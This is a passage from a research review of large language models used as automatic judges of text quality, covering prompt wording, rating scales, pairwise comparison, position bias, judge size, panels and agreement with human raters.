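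Averages can also stay the same while the scores of individual texts change. Suppose teachers give three human-written stories 3, 4 and 5. One prompt produces the same scores, and another produces 5, 4 and 3. If every machine-written story gets a 2 under both prompts, the human-written stories average two points higher under both. But across the human-written stories, the correlation with the teachers' scores is 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second.

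Chiang and Lee's follow-up, *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), supports this reading. They added a similar human-rater persona to G-Eval's prompts and measured correlations on SummEval. ChatGPT's Pearson correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.308 for coherence and from 0.370 to 0.248 for consistency. Part of the drop may come from averaging five answers per summary instead of 20, though they report that the number makes little difference from five upwards. A persona that did not change the preference between two groups of stories could therefore still make the ranking of single summaries much worse, so the two early studies do not really disagree.

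### Scale and answer format

Kocmi and Federmann tested their four answer formats (two 0 to 100 scales, stars and quality labels) with and without a reference, which makes eight translation prompts. These are the percentages of system pairs that each model put in the same order as people did:

| Model | Lowest of eight prompts | Highest of eight prompts | Quality labels, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
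| Davinci-002 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 78.1 |
| ChatGPT | 81.0 | 87.2 | 83.6 |
| Davinci-003 | 78.8 | 88.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.0 | 89.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |

The prompt with quality labels and no reference was the worst of the eight for three models, but it tied for best when used with GPT-4. It accounts for most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wide range, because that model's next-lowest result was 82.5%. GPT-4's range of 3.6 points is a difference of only about ten system pairs.

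Kocmi and Federmann conclude that their least constrained prompt, the plain 0 to 100 scale, performed best. Their results do not support this very well. With a reference, the star prompt beat the 0 to 100 scale on four of the five models in the table.

Two prompts can be about equally accurate and still produce different distributions of scores. Without a reference, GPT-4 gave a perfect 100 to 14.1% of translations with the plain 0 to 100 prompt and to 22.8% with the other 0 to 100 prompt. A developer who publishes only translations with a perfect score would accept about 60% more from the same set after switching from the plain prompt to the other one.

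### Adding a reference

A reference gives the model more information, but it can also change the standard the model applies. With the 0 to 100 prompt, adding a reference lowered ChatGPT's correlation on stories from 0.507 to 0.411. The correlation fell further for the informativeness of NewsRoom summaries, from 0.578 to 0.429 with the 0 to 100 prompt and from 0.557 to 0.404 with the star prompt. NewsRoom's raters had scored the summaries without comparing them with a reference. If ChatGPT penalized summaries for omitting something in the reference, it was applying a standard that the raters had not used.

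In translation evaluation, including a reference translation in the prompt helped Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 with all four answer formats. GPT-4 gained about two points with the plain 0 to 100 prompt and with stars, but lost two with quality labels and a fraction of a point with the other 0 to 100 prompt. A model that can compare the translation directly with the source may need a reference less.

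### Describing the quality to be judged

Fu and colleagues found that, in likelihood scoring, an instruction naming the quality raised the average correlations on SummEval by only about 0.01 to 0.02. They compared it with no instruction at all, so even these small gains cannot be attributed to the definition of the quality alone.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On RealSumm, the instruction raised Curie's correlation from 0.361 to 0.451 but lowered that of the larger Davinci-001 from 0.360 to 0.339. On the restaurant descriptions in SFRES, the instruction raised the GPT-2 models' average on fluency from 0.200 to 0.331 and lowered the GPT-3 models' average on informativeness from 0.304 to 0.251.

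Rewording the definition made a much bigger difference in one experiment. Fu and colleagues had Curie score how interesting chatbot replies were. With the definition "Is this response interesting to the conversation?", the correlation with human ratings was 0.308. It rose to 0.486 when the definition also covered how specific and engaging the reply was, and to 0.514 when they added correctness and relevance.

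The higher correlation from the longer definition is less encouraging than it looks. The researchers added qualities in order of how closely human ratings of each one followed human ratings of interest on the same data. A user with no human ratings would not know which qualities to add. The longer definition also covers five things at once, so the higher correlation may come from measuring general quality better, rather than interest.

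### Evaluation steps and rubrics

G-Eval has the model write its own evaluation steps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, these steps raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation on SummEval only from 0.500 to 0.514, and most of that gain was in fluency.

The fluency result is doubtful. Chiang and Lee examined the files released with G-Eval and found that the fluency scores came from a prompt without the steps, while the scores for the other qualities came from prompts with them. The released fluency prompt also used different criteria from those used by SummEval's raters, and a scale of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5. Even with the released GPT-4 answers and code, they could not reproduce the published correlations. This weakens the argument, made earlier from the same figures, that guidance helps a model judge fluency.

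They then ran their own comparison with ChatGPT, averaging 20 answers for each summary. The table shows Pearson correlations on SummEval, pooled over all the summaries. Only the first row includes generated steps:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
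| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

The generated steps helped with three qualities and hurt fluency. All four differences were statistically significant, but the sample-level Kendall's tau for fluency rose slightly, from 0.177 to 0.203, so the result for fluency depends on the measure. On the Topical-Chat dialogue data, the steps made no significant difference to three qualities and lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.311. Chiang and Lee are not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

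The faulty fluency prompt provides some evidence on whether models follow a detailed rubric at all. Chiang and Lee found that its mismatched scale and criteria significantly lowered the correlation when ChatGPT had to write an analysis before rating. They think the model follows the rubric more closely when it has to write an analysis. If so, a rubric matters most in prompts that ask for an analysis, and a model allowed to give only a number may ignore much of it. That would fit Hu and colleagues' finding that models were sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt left the criterion blank.

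A rubric that the model follows closely can reduce agreement with human ratings if it differs from the one the raters used. A developer who wants scores that match a particular set of human ratings should copy the raters' definitions and scale exactly.

### Asking for an explanation

Changing the form of the answer helped ChatGPT much more than adding steps did. The "free answer" prompt replaced G-Eval's "score only" form with a question such as "How coherent is the summary?" and put no limit on the reply. The average correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.434, although most replies still contained only a number. Chiang and Lee infer that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes. But they also changed the wording of the question, which could explain some of the improvement.

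Asking for an explanation after the rating raised the average to 0.498, even though an explanation written afterwards cannot influence the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to justify its rating tends to choose one that is easy to justify, and that such ratings are closer to people's, but they did not test this. Asking for the analysis first gave the highest average, 0.524, but did worse on relevance than asking for it afterwards. They recommend always asking for an explanation, whether before or after the rating.

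The advantage carried over to dialogue, where the average rose from 0.442 with "score only" to 0.537 with a rating followed by an explanation. (The results for analysis first are harder to use. The paper gives identical Pearson correlations for pooled and for sample-level agreement on dialogue, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Prompts that ask for an explanation also seem less sensitive to other changes, though the evidence is weaker than Chiang and Lee suggest. They lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, again with five answers per summary instead of 20. These are averages over the four SummEval qualities:

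| Prompt | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with steps | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.293 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.498 | 0.473 | 0.485 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.523 | 0.472 | 0.446 |

The prompt that asked for the explanation last was stable, but the one that asked for analysis first lost 0.077, almost as much as the "score only" prompt, which lost 0.093. Chiang and Lee nevertheless describe both kinds of explanation as robust. A lower temperature makes repeated answers more alike, so averaging them adds fewer distinctions between summaries, which may explain the drop for "score only".

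With personas, both explanation prompts again did better than "score only". But for one of the two personas, the four results from the prompt that asks for a rating before an explanation are identical to those in the temperature test at 0.7, which looks like another copying error.

### Searching through many prompts

These studies each compared a handful of prompts. The Eval4NLP competition, described in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models* (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023), was designed to explore many more. Entrants had to choose from six open models and could not train them. They could change only the prompts, the way they extracted scores, and how they combined models. The test texts came from recent Wikipedia articles, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them before.

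The organizers' simple baseline prompt, lightly adapted from GEMBA's 0 to 100 prompt, was hard to beat. For summaries, the baseline on the best large model had a Kendall's tau of 0.600 with human scores, compared with 0.612 and 0.603 for the two leading teams. For translation with large models, no team beat the baseline. On English to German, it scored 0.362, compared with 0.245 for the best team, which had added worked examples to its prompt.

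The team iML's summarization entry, one of the leading ones, used a single zero-shot prompt that asked about the summary's syntax. The human scores combined relevance, factual accuracy and readability, yet iML's scores correlated with them at 0.615 using a small model. We would expect this if the models rated overall quality regardless of what the prompt asked about.

The small-model translation track was the exception. Its winner reached 0.491 on English to German, while the best simple baseline on a small model reached 0.189. The winner used likelihood scoring with several worked examples and averaged over ten prompts, so it was not zero-shot, and its result provides little evidence about the effect of wording in a rating prompt.

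Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation*, searched more systematically. They made 720 prompts from every combination of 24 task descriptions, 10 answer formats and three overall structures. The task descriptions ranged from neutral to polite, sceptical and threatening. The three structures were a direct request for a score, an instruction to think step by step, and an instruction to describe emotions before thinking. Seven open models judged translations and summaries with every prompt, without references.

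No prompt suited every model. Leiter and Eger looked at the top 2% of prompts for each task. Quality labels appeared in 90.2% of these prompts for Llama 3 70B and 80.4% for the translation model Tower, but only 8% for OpenOrca-Platypus2, which did better with numbers. Leiter and Eger suspect that shared training data explains why some models do best with similar prompts.

Leiter and Eger's results also show that the value of asking for reasoning depends on the model, so ChatGPT's large gains may not extend to others. One of the two step-by-step structures appeared in 86.2% of Tower's best prompts, but in less than 10% of the best prompts for four of the seven models. The test may have put reasoning at a disadvantage, because they cut replies off after 180 tokens and a long explanation could reach that limit before the model gave its judgment.

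Small changes in format could also alter which model looked best. The models' ranking stayed much the same when the scale ran from −100 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, but it changed a great deal when the scale became −1 to 1 or when one set of quality labels replaced another. A researcher who compares evaluators with a single prompt may therefore be measuring which model that prompt suits.

Leiter and Eger found that the median result for a prompt component best predicted how it would do in a new setting. To choose between labels and numbers, for instance, a developer would compare the median correlation of all the prompts that ask for labels with the median for those that ask for numbers. The best result of each kind is less informative because it may depend on a lucky combination with the rest of the prompt.

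### Are stronger models less sensitive?

GPT-4's results in Kocmi and Federmann's test suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the prompt. Its accuracy varied by 3.6 points across the eight prompts, compared with 6.2 points for ChatGPT and about 10 for the two Davinci models. But GPT-4 is only one strong model from 2023, and these figures cover only its judgments of whole systems. An evaluator whose accuracy is already close to the maximum also has less room to vary.

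Large models can still have the preferences that Leiter and Eger observed. Llama 3 70B had the strongest preference for labels of any model they tested, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B had no clear preference. Their analysis shows which formats appear among a model's best prompts, but it does not measure how much agreement a user loses by choosing another format.

In the 2025 translation contest, GPT-4.1 did worse on single segments than GPT-4.1 mini did with a different prompt, which is a reason for caution with newer models. Ties probably explain some of the difference, but the number of ties also depends on the prompt. At most, these results support the claim that a strong model's ranking of whole systems changes little with the prompt. A developer who needs scores for single texts should still test several prompts.

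### Choosing the prompt on the test data

If a researcher tests several prompts and reports only the best result, that result tends to overstate the prompt's correlation with human ratings. Suppose that every prompt has a true correlation of 0.40, and that chance moves each measured correlation up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest measured correlation will average about 0.43 among eight prompts and about 0.46 among 720. In practice, prompts tested on the same texts share some of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

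Entrants to Eval4NLP had many chances to fit their methods to the data. They submitted 1,048 sets of scores on the development data, 417 of them from one participant. The final test used new texts, and Leiter and colleagues capped submissions at ten a day to limit this kind of tuning. Eleven participants still made 248 submissions.

Leiter and Eger tried to avoid the problem by running all 720 prompts on one set of texts, picking nine, and testing those on other data. They also tested the prompt of DSBA, the team with the highest score for summaries in Eval4NLP. On the summaries from that competition's final test, DSBA's prompt reached a Kendall's tau of 0.600, compared with 0.549 for Leiter and Eger's best prompt. On Seahorse, a multilingual set of summaries, DSBA's prompt reached only 0.373, compared with 0.448 for Leiter and Eger's best prompt there.

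Reporting results for every prompt shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of prompt. In Kocmi and Federmann's test, the best earlier metric had an accuracy of 85.0%. GPT-4 beat it with all eight prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so with only five of the eight. A researcher who tried just one prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo could have concluded either that it beat the metric or that it didn't.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one part of the human-rated data and report its agreement with the human ratings on the rest. A dataset such as SummEval should be split by article. Otherwise, summaries of the same article can end up in both parts, and a prompt that happens to suit that article will have an advantage both when it is chosen and when its agreement is reported.

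## Which way of asking, and which model, gives the most reliable scores?

A strong model can rank texts well by scoring each one, but it gives many similar texts the same score. Comparing those texts directly can then separate them. Small open models are poor at scoring texts but much better at comparing them. The best evidence for this comes from studies that ran several methods on the same texts. Studies of a single method differ in their texts, models and prompts, so they cannot show which method works better for which model.

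### Stated scores or comparisons?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, tested three methods on news summaries, chatbot conversations, short stories and paraphrases of tweets. In the first, ChatGPT stated a score from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose the better of two texts or called them equal. The third used a yes/no question, such as whether a storyline was well written, and took the model's confidence in "yes" as the score.

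This yes/no method differs from likelihood scoring, which uses the probability of the words in the evaluated text. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT's token probabilities, so the researchers used Davinci-003 for the yes/no scores. Only the other two methods used the same model.

The table shows Kendall correlations (tau-b) with human judgements on 200 pairs of texts from each dataset. ChatGPT always gave its most probable answer. The figures for SummEval and FED are averages over the rated qualities.

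| Dataset | ChatGPT, stated score | Davinci-003, confidence in "yes" | ChatGPT, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, summaries | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| FED, conversations | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| OpenMEVA-ROC, stories | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Twitter-Para, paraphrases | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Stated scores came first on all four datasets and comparisons came last. With only 200 pairs, the gap on paraphrases could easily be due to chance, but the gap on stories is less likely to be.

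On the stories that people had rated most alike, Davinci-003's confidence scores had the highest correlation, at 0.28, compared with 0.17 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.10 for its comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores helped because they are decimals and can separate texts that get the same whole-number score.

When ChatGPT reasoned before comparing two stories, it often concluded that both were equally poor. When asked for the worse story instead of the better one, it also gave answers that contradicted its original ones. The researchers suspect that the low quality of the stories made the choices unstable. If so, comparisons might work better on good texts, but the study did not test this.

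*LLM Comparative Assessment* reached the opposite conclusion with much smaller models, from the open FlanT5 and Llama 2 families. The researchers had each model rate every summary from 1 to 10, then used G-Eval's prompts and probability weighting, and finally compared every pair of summaries in both orders. They also listed Fu and colleagues' likelihood scores from the same FlanT5 models, which come from a sample of SummEval. These are the Spearman correlations on SummEval, averaged over the four dimensions:

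| Model | Direct rating | Probability-weighted rating | Likelihood scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5, 3 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5, 11 billion | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.27 | – | 0.27 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.07 | 0.35 | – | 0.39 |

Comparison beat direct rating by at least 0.20 with every model in the table. But with FlanT5, likelihood scoring did about as well as comparison, and it needs only one pass per summary, while comparison needs 240 answers per article. With the smaller Llama 2 model, weighting the direct rating scores by their probabilities closed the gap with comparison.

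Direct rating was also at a disadvantage in this test because each rating was a single random draw at temperature 1. Each summary took part in 30 comparisons, and every comparison used the model's probabilities. Part of the gap therefore exists because the researchers collected more information about each summary through comparisons than through direct rating.

Comparison also worked better than rating for podcast summaries. Switching from rating to comparison raised the correlation among summaries of the same episode from 0.25 to 0.46 with the larger Llama 2 model, and from 0.03 to 0.37 with the smaller one. With the smaller model, though, the two methods ranked whole systems about equally well (0.885 for rating and 0.882 for comparison), because errors on single summaries average out.

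WebNLG, a set of texts written from structured facts, was an exception. In judging whether a text matched the facts, FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.39 by rating and 0.13 by comparing. The researchers suggest that only models above about 10 billion parameters can interpret such data, but that doesn't explain why the same small model did much better by rating. Neither FlanT5 nor Llama 2 matched METEOR, an older overlap metric, which reached 0.63.

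### Why the two studies disagree

ChatGPT was good at rating summaries, and the small open models were not. FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters reached about the same correlation on SummEval by comparing summaries as ChatGPT had reached by rating them. This shows that comparison can help a model that rates poorly, but not that it would improve one that rates well.

The two studies also measured different things. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked single choices, whereas *LLM Comparative Assessment* combined hundreds of choices into a ranking, so one wrong choice had little effect. Consistent with the first study, Shen and colleagues found that for closely matched summarization systems, ChatGPT agreed with people slightly less often when it compared summaries than when it scored them.

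Tests with stronger models suggest that the main problem with stated scores is ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on six chatbots' answers to the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench with the verdicts of 58 people, mostly graduate students.

On the first part of each question, GPT-4's comparisons agreed with people 66% of the time and its scores for individual answers agreed 60% of the time, when ties counted as verdicts. With ties excluded, both methods agreed with people 85% of the time, but scoring produced more ties.

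Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same problem with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of chat answers. Direct scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of the pairs and comparisons on 3.9%. Landesberg measured the benefit of each method as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of the best possible choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}$$

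Recovery was 21.1% with direct scores and 61.2% with comparisons. Both figures are higher because they include 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad. A more telling test is the 3,662 pairs whose answers GPT-5 scored equally although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers it had given the same score.

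That gain did not extend to choosing the best of four answers. In a stricter test with a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than direct scoring for GPT-4.1-mini, and also in a small trial with GPT-5. An earlier analysis had suggested a large improvement, but only 0.02% of its prompts had comparisons for every pair. Developers who need to choose among several texts should test the method on that task, because success on pairs doesn't guarantee success with larger sets.

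A compromise is to show the model two texts and ask it to grade each one, so that it can use one as a point of comparison for the other. *MENLO* (2025) tested this on responses in 47 languages. The method predicted people's preferences up to 18.0% better than grading each response alone, and it improved the F1 score of the grades by up to 12.4%.

### Position bias

An evaluator has position bias if it tends to prefer a text because of where the text appears in the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, measured this by having GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge answers to 80 questions twice, swapping the order the second time. One answer always came from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model:

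| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, a researcher could make Vicuna look far worse or far better than ChatGPT just by choosing which answer came first, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. The order affected GPT-4's judgements much less when one answer was clearly better, as in most comparisons with Alpaca, a weaker open model.

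Zheng and colleagues used a harder test, in which models compared two answers that the same GPT-3.5 model had written to each question. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude v1 in 23.8%. Many of these answers were about equally good, so order would matter less often in an ordinary comparison.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 favored the first answer in half of the cases and the second in 1.2%. ChatGPT, from the same family of models, favored the second answer in Wang, Li and colleagues' test. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, the smaller Llama 2 model chose the first summary in 41% of coherence comparisons, and in 68% after a small change in wording.

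Newer models still show position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. Both models had significant position bias on 24 individual questions, even though GPT-4.1-mini's figure of 17 looks close to balanced. Opposite biases on different questions can cancel out in an average.

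### How to correct for position

Suppose that an evaluator compares two summaries, X and Y, of an article about a library that will close in May. X includes the date and Y leaves it out. The evaluator leans towards whichever summary comes second:

| Order | Probability that the first summary is better | Choice with a threshold of 0.5 | Choice with a threshold of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0.40 | Y | X |
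| Y, then X | 0.30 | X | X |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, X loses in one order, where its probability is 0.40, and wins in the other, where it is 0.70. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a candidate must win in both orders, so this pair would be a tie. Averaging the two probabilities keeps more information and gives X a narrow win at 0.55.

*LLM Comparative Assessment* instead changes the threshold. The researchers set it so that, over a collection of pairs shown in both orders, the first text wins half the time. If that threshold is 0.35, X wins in both orders, as the last column shows. They describe the same correction as a reweighting of the probability p that the first text is better:

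$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + (1-p)}$$

Here α is about 1.86, which turns 0.40 into 0.55 and 0.30 into 0.44. The correction needs probabilities, from the model itself or from repeated sampling, but no human ratings. Averaged over the qualities tested on summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data, it raised the correlation of the larger FlanT5 model, which had the strongest bias, from 0.447 to 0.485. The other three models gained between 0.002 and 0.012.

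Wang, Li and colleagues asked for an explanation before the scores and averaged six samples, three with the two answers in each order. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, and the cost for 80 questions rose from $2.00 to $6.38. Most of GPT-4's gain came from the explanations and the extra samples, since six samples in a single order reached 60.9%. Splitting the samples between both orders added only 1.6 points for GPT-4, or about one question out of 80, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT.

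The same study also compared asking ChatGPT to choose the better of two answers with asking it to score both. ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 50.2% of the time when it chose and 44.4% when it scored. With the corrections for unstable verdicts, the figures rose to 60.3% and 58.7%, so most of the apparent advantage of choosing disappeared.

### What tuning does to likelihood scores

A model that answers questions well can be worse at likelihood scoring. Fu and colleagues report that Davinci-003, the model tuned on human feedback, did worse than the older Davinci-001 in most of their settings, not only on dialogue.

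Tuning may have shifted probabilities towards the kind of answer the model itself would write. For example, an untuned model might give the words of a short, witty reply an average probability of 0.30 and those of a dull but polite reply 0.20. After tuning towards polite, complete answers, the averages could be 0.05 and 0.15, which would reverse the ranking.

Chen, Wang and colleagues' yes/no scores suggest that tuning does not harm a model's ability to judge a text when asked. Davinci-003 did far better than Davinci-001 at answering a question about quality. Its sample-level Spearman correlation for the coherence of summaries was 0.574, against −0.017 for the older model. For paraphrases, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.158.

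There are two reasons for caution. Davinci-003 also came from a newer generation of models, so tuning was not the only difference. In Fu and colleagues' tests on summaries, Davinci-003 was also significantly better than Davinci-001, perhaps because a conventional news summary is close to what a tuned model would write. Developers who use likelihood scoring should test both a tuned and an untuned version of the model if both are available.

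### Do larger and newer models judge better?

Larger models are usually better judges, but the gain from size can stop early. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports an audit of eight judges. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The audit used three sets of paired answers, mostly to chat questions and instructions, and one set of individually graded answers.

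On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 61.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 67.8%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest and largest models were almost equal, at 77.9% and 76.9%.

After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was significant, and only on two of the four datasets. No step from one MiniMax release to the next was significant on any dataset. This is evidence that small upgrades often change little. Larger steps may still help, since several small gains can add up.

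The stronger judges were also less biased by the order of the two answers. Swapping the order changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. But the newest MiniMax release had the 14.7% rate, so developers still need to swap the order when they use a recent model.

Other comparisons found larger differences. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had models rate each answer on its own from 1 to 5, then checked whether the better answer got the higher score. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 80.0% accuracy across five test sets, and 11 open models averaged 67.8%. Giving the open models a reference answer raised their average to 73.6%, which closed about half the gap.

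Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2. Larger, more expensive models were not always better, since GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.47 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.42. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg treats them as a proxy for true quality. If another model had influenced them, judges similar to that model would look better than they are.

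None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and most use chat answers. They support choosing a capable model over a very small one, but they don't show which of today's leading models best judges summaries or stories.

### Trained evaluators

A trained evaluator is often the best choice for the task it was trained on but a poor one for other tasks. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, the trained evaluator UniEval averaged a correlation of 0.47 on SummEval, slightly above the best zero-shot comparison at 0.44. On podcast summaries, UniEval's correlation fell to 0.23, half of what the larger Llama 2 model reached by comparing summaries. On the fluency of WebNLG's texts, UniEval reached 0.22, below even BLEU at 0.36.

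The translation results are consistent with this, since trained evaluators did well on language pairs for which they had human ratings. After the ratings and training are paid for, each further score costs little, so a trained evaluator is attractive to a team that will judge the same kind of text many thousands of times.

Researchers have also trained language models as general judges. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts and had position, knowledge and format biases much like those of prompted judges. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on another judge's verdicts can learn its errors too.

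### Panels of models

A panel can improve on one judge if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, and the panel takes three times as many model calls as one judge.

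Repeated answers from one model are close to the second case. In Yang, Hou and Yang's audit, the errors in repeated Qwen3 answers on LLMBar correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Using five votes from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Mixing models is more promising. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) report in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Mixed panels in the 2026 audit did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent, but a panel can still beat a single judge when its members share some mistakes.

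Giving every judge an equal vote makes little sense if one is much better than the others. *Who can we trust?* (2026) therefore estimates how reliable each judge is when combining their comparisons. A developer with some human ratings can more simply check each judge against them and drop those whose agreement is close to chance.

A debate between LLM judges may be no more accurate than the best judge alone. In the 2026 audit, a debate between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the much stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%. The debate program also replaced unreadable answers with default verdicts and didn't record how often it did so, so the effect of the discussion itself can't be measured.

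### Agent-based judges

An agent-based judge gathers or checks evidence before it gives a verdict. It might search for a source, run code or assign separate checks to several models. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, found no uniform advantage over models trained to reason about which answer is better. Their review compares the two kinds of judge on three shared benchmarks:

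| Benchmark | Best agent-based judge | Best trained reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 67.7% |

All three figures in the middle column come from one agent-based system, TIR-Judge. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, every other agent-based judge in the review did worse than all three trained reasoning judges. These benchmarks cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, but don't directly test whether gathering evidence makes a verdict more reliable.

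The evidence on summaries, stories and dialogue is even thinner, because systems report results on different datasets. A judge of a news summary usually has the whole article already, so a search may add nothing. An agent is more clearly useful when a text makes claims that can't be checked against its source, such as a claim that a medical recommendation follows current guidelines.

Every search, tool call or exchange between models adds cost and delay, and a poor search result can lead to a wrong final verdict. For most of the tasks in this report, a better model, a few repeated scores or a comparison in both orders is a cheaper and sensible first step.

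### Matching the method to the task

| Task | Best-supported method | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking summaries with a strong model | Direct or probability-weighted rating | Moderate; several studies, mostly on older systems' summaries | Many ties and unreliable results on close pairs |
| Ranking summaries with a small open model | Likelihood scoring or pairwise comparison | Moderate; few tests with the same model | Comparison needs many calls and has position bias |
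| Ranking translation systems | Direct rating or error marking with a strong model | Strong; several annual contests | Results vary between languages |
| Scoring single translations | Trained evaluator, if ratings exist for the language pair | Moderate; good results until 2024, unclear ones in 2025 | Less reliable on unfamiliar languages and texts |
| Judging short stories | Direct rating with a strong model | Moderate for early machine-written stories, weak for literary quality | Little testing on good stories |
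| Judging dialogue | Direct or probability-weighted rating | Moderate; results conflict between datasets | Human raters often disagree |
| Describing data | LLM evaluator alongside an overlap metric | Weak; no consistent winner | Small models may misread structured facts |
| Choosing between two chat answers | Pairwise comparison in both orders | Strong for two answers, mixed for four | Twice the calls, and close pairs may still tie |
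| Checking claims that need outside evidence | Agent-based judge | Weak; few direct tests | High cost and errors in the evidence it gathers |

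## Can these scores replace human ratings?

An LLM evaluator can reasonably replace some human ratings if a test on the same kind of text shows that it does about as well as another human rater. Most studies report only a correlation, which can't show this. The answer also depends on who the human raters are, because the same model can agree well with one group and hardly at all with another.

### The case for replacement

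Chiang and Lee argue largely from practical experience. They paid $140 for a teacher to rate 200 stories, and Davinci-003 did the same job for less than $5. Hiring the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while the model took a few hours.

They also argue that a model's ratings are easier to repeat. Researchers can rarely hire the same people again, and people who have already done the task may answer differently the second time. With a model, researchers can reuse the prompt, settings and random seed. A model also rates each story separately, whereas the teachers said they took some time to settle on a standard. Finally, using a model can spare people from reading violent or hateful texts, although some models refuse to rate them.

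Cheap human ratings can also be very poor, like those of the crowd workers who could not tell GPT-2's stories from human-written ones. But doing better than those workers is a low standard, and Chiang and Lee don't recommend giving up human ratings. They suggest that developers use a model for quick checks while building a system, then have people rate its output before release.

### How disagreement limits a correlation

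Even the teachers agreed poorly on some questions. For likability, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 on the human-written stories and −0.21 on GPT-2's, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All three gave the same likability rating to only 3.5% of GPT-2's stories, compared with the 4% expected if each had picked a number from 1 to 5 at random.

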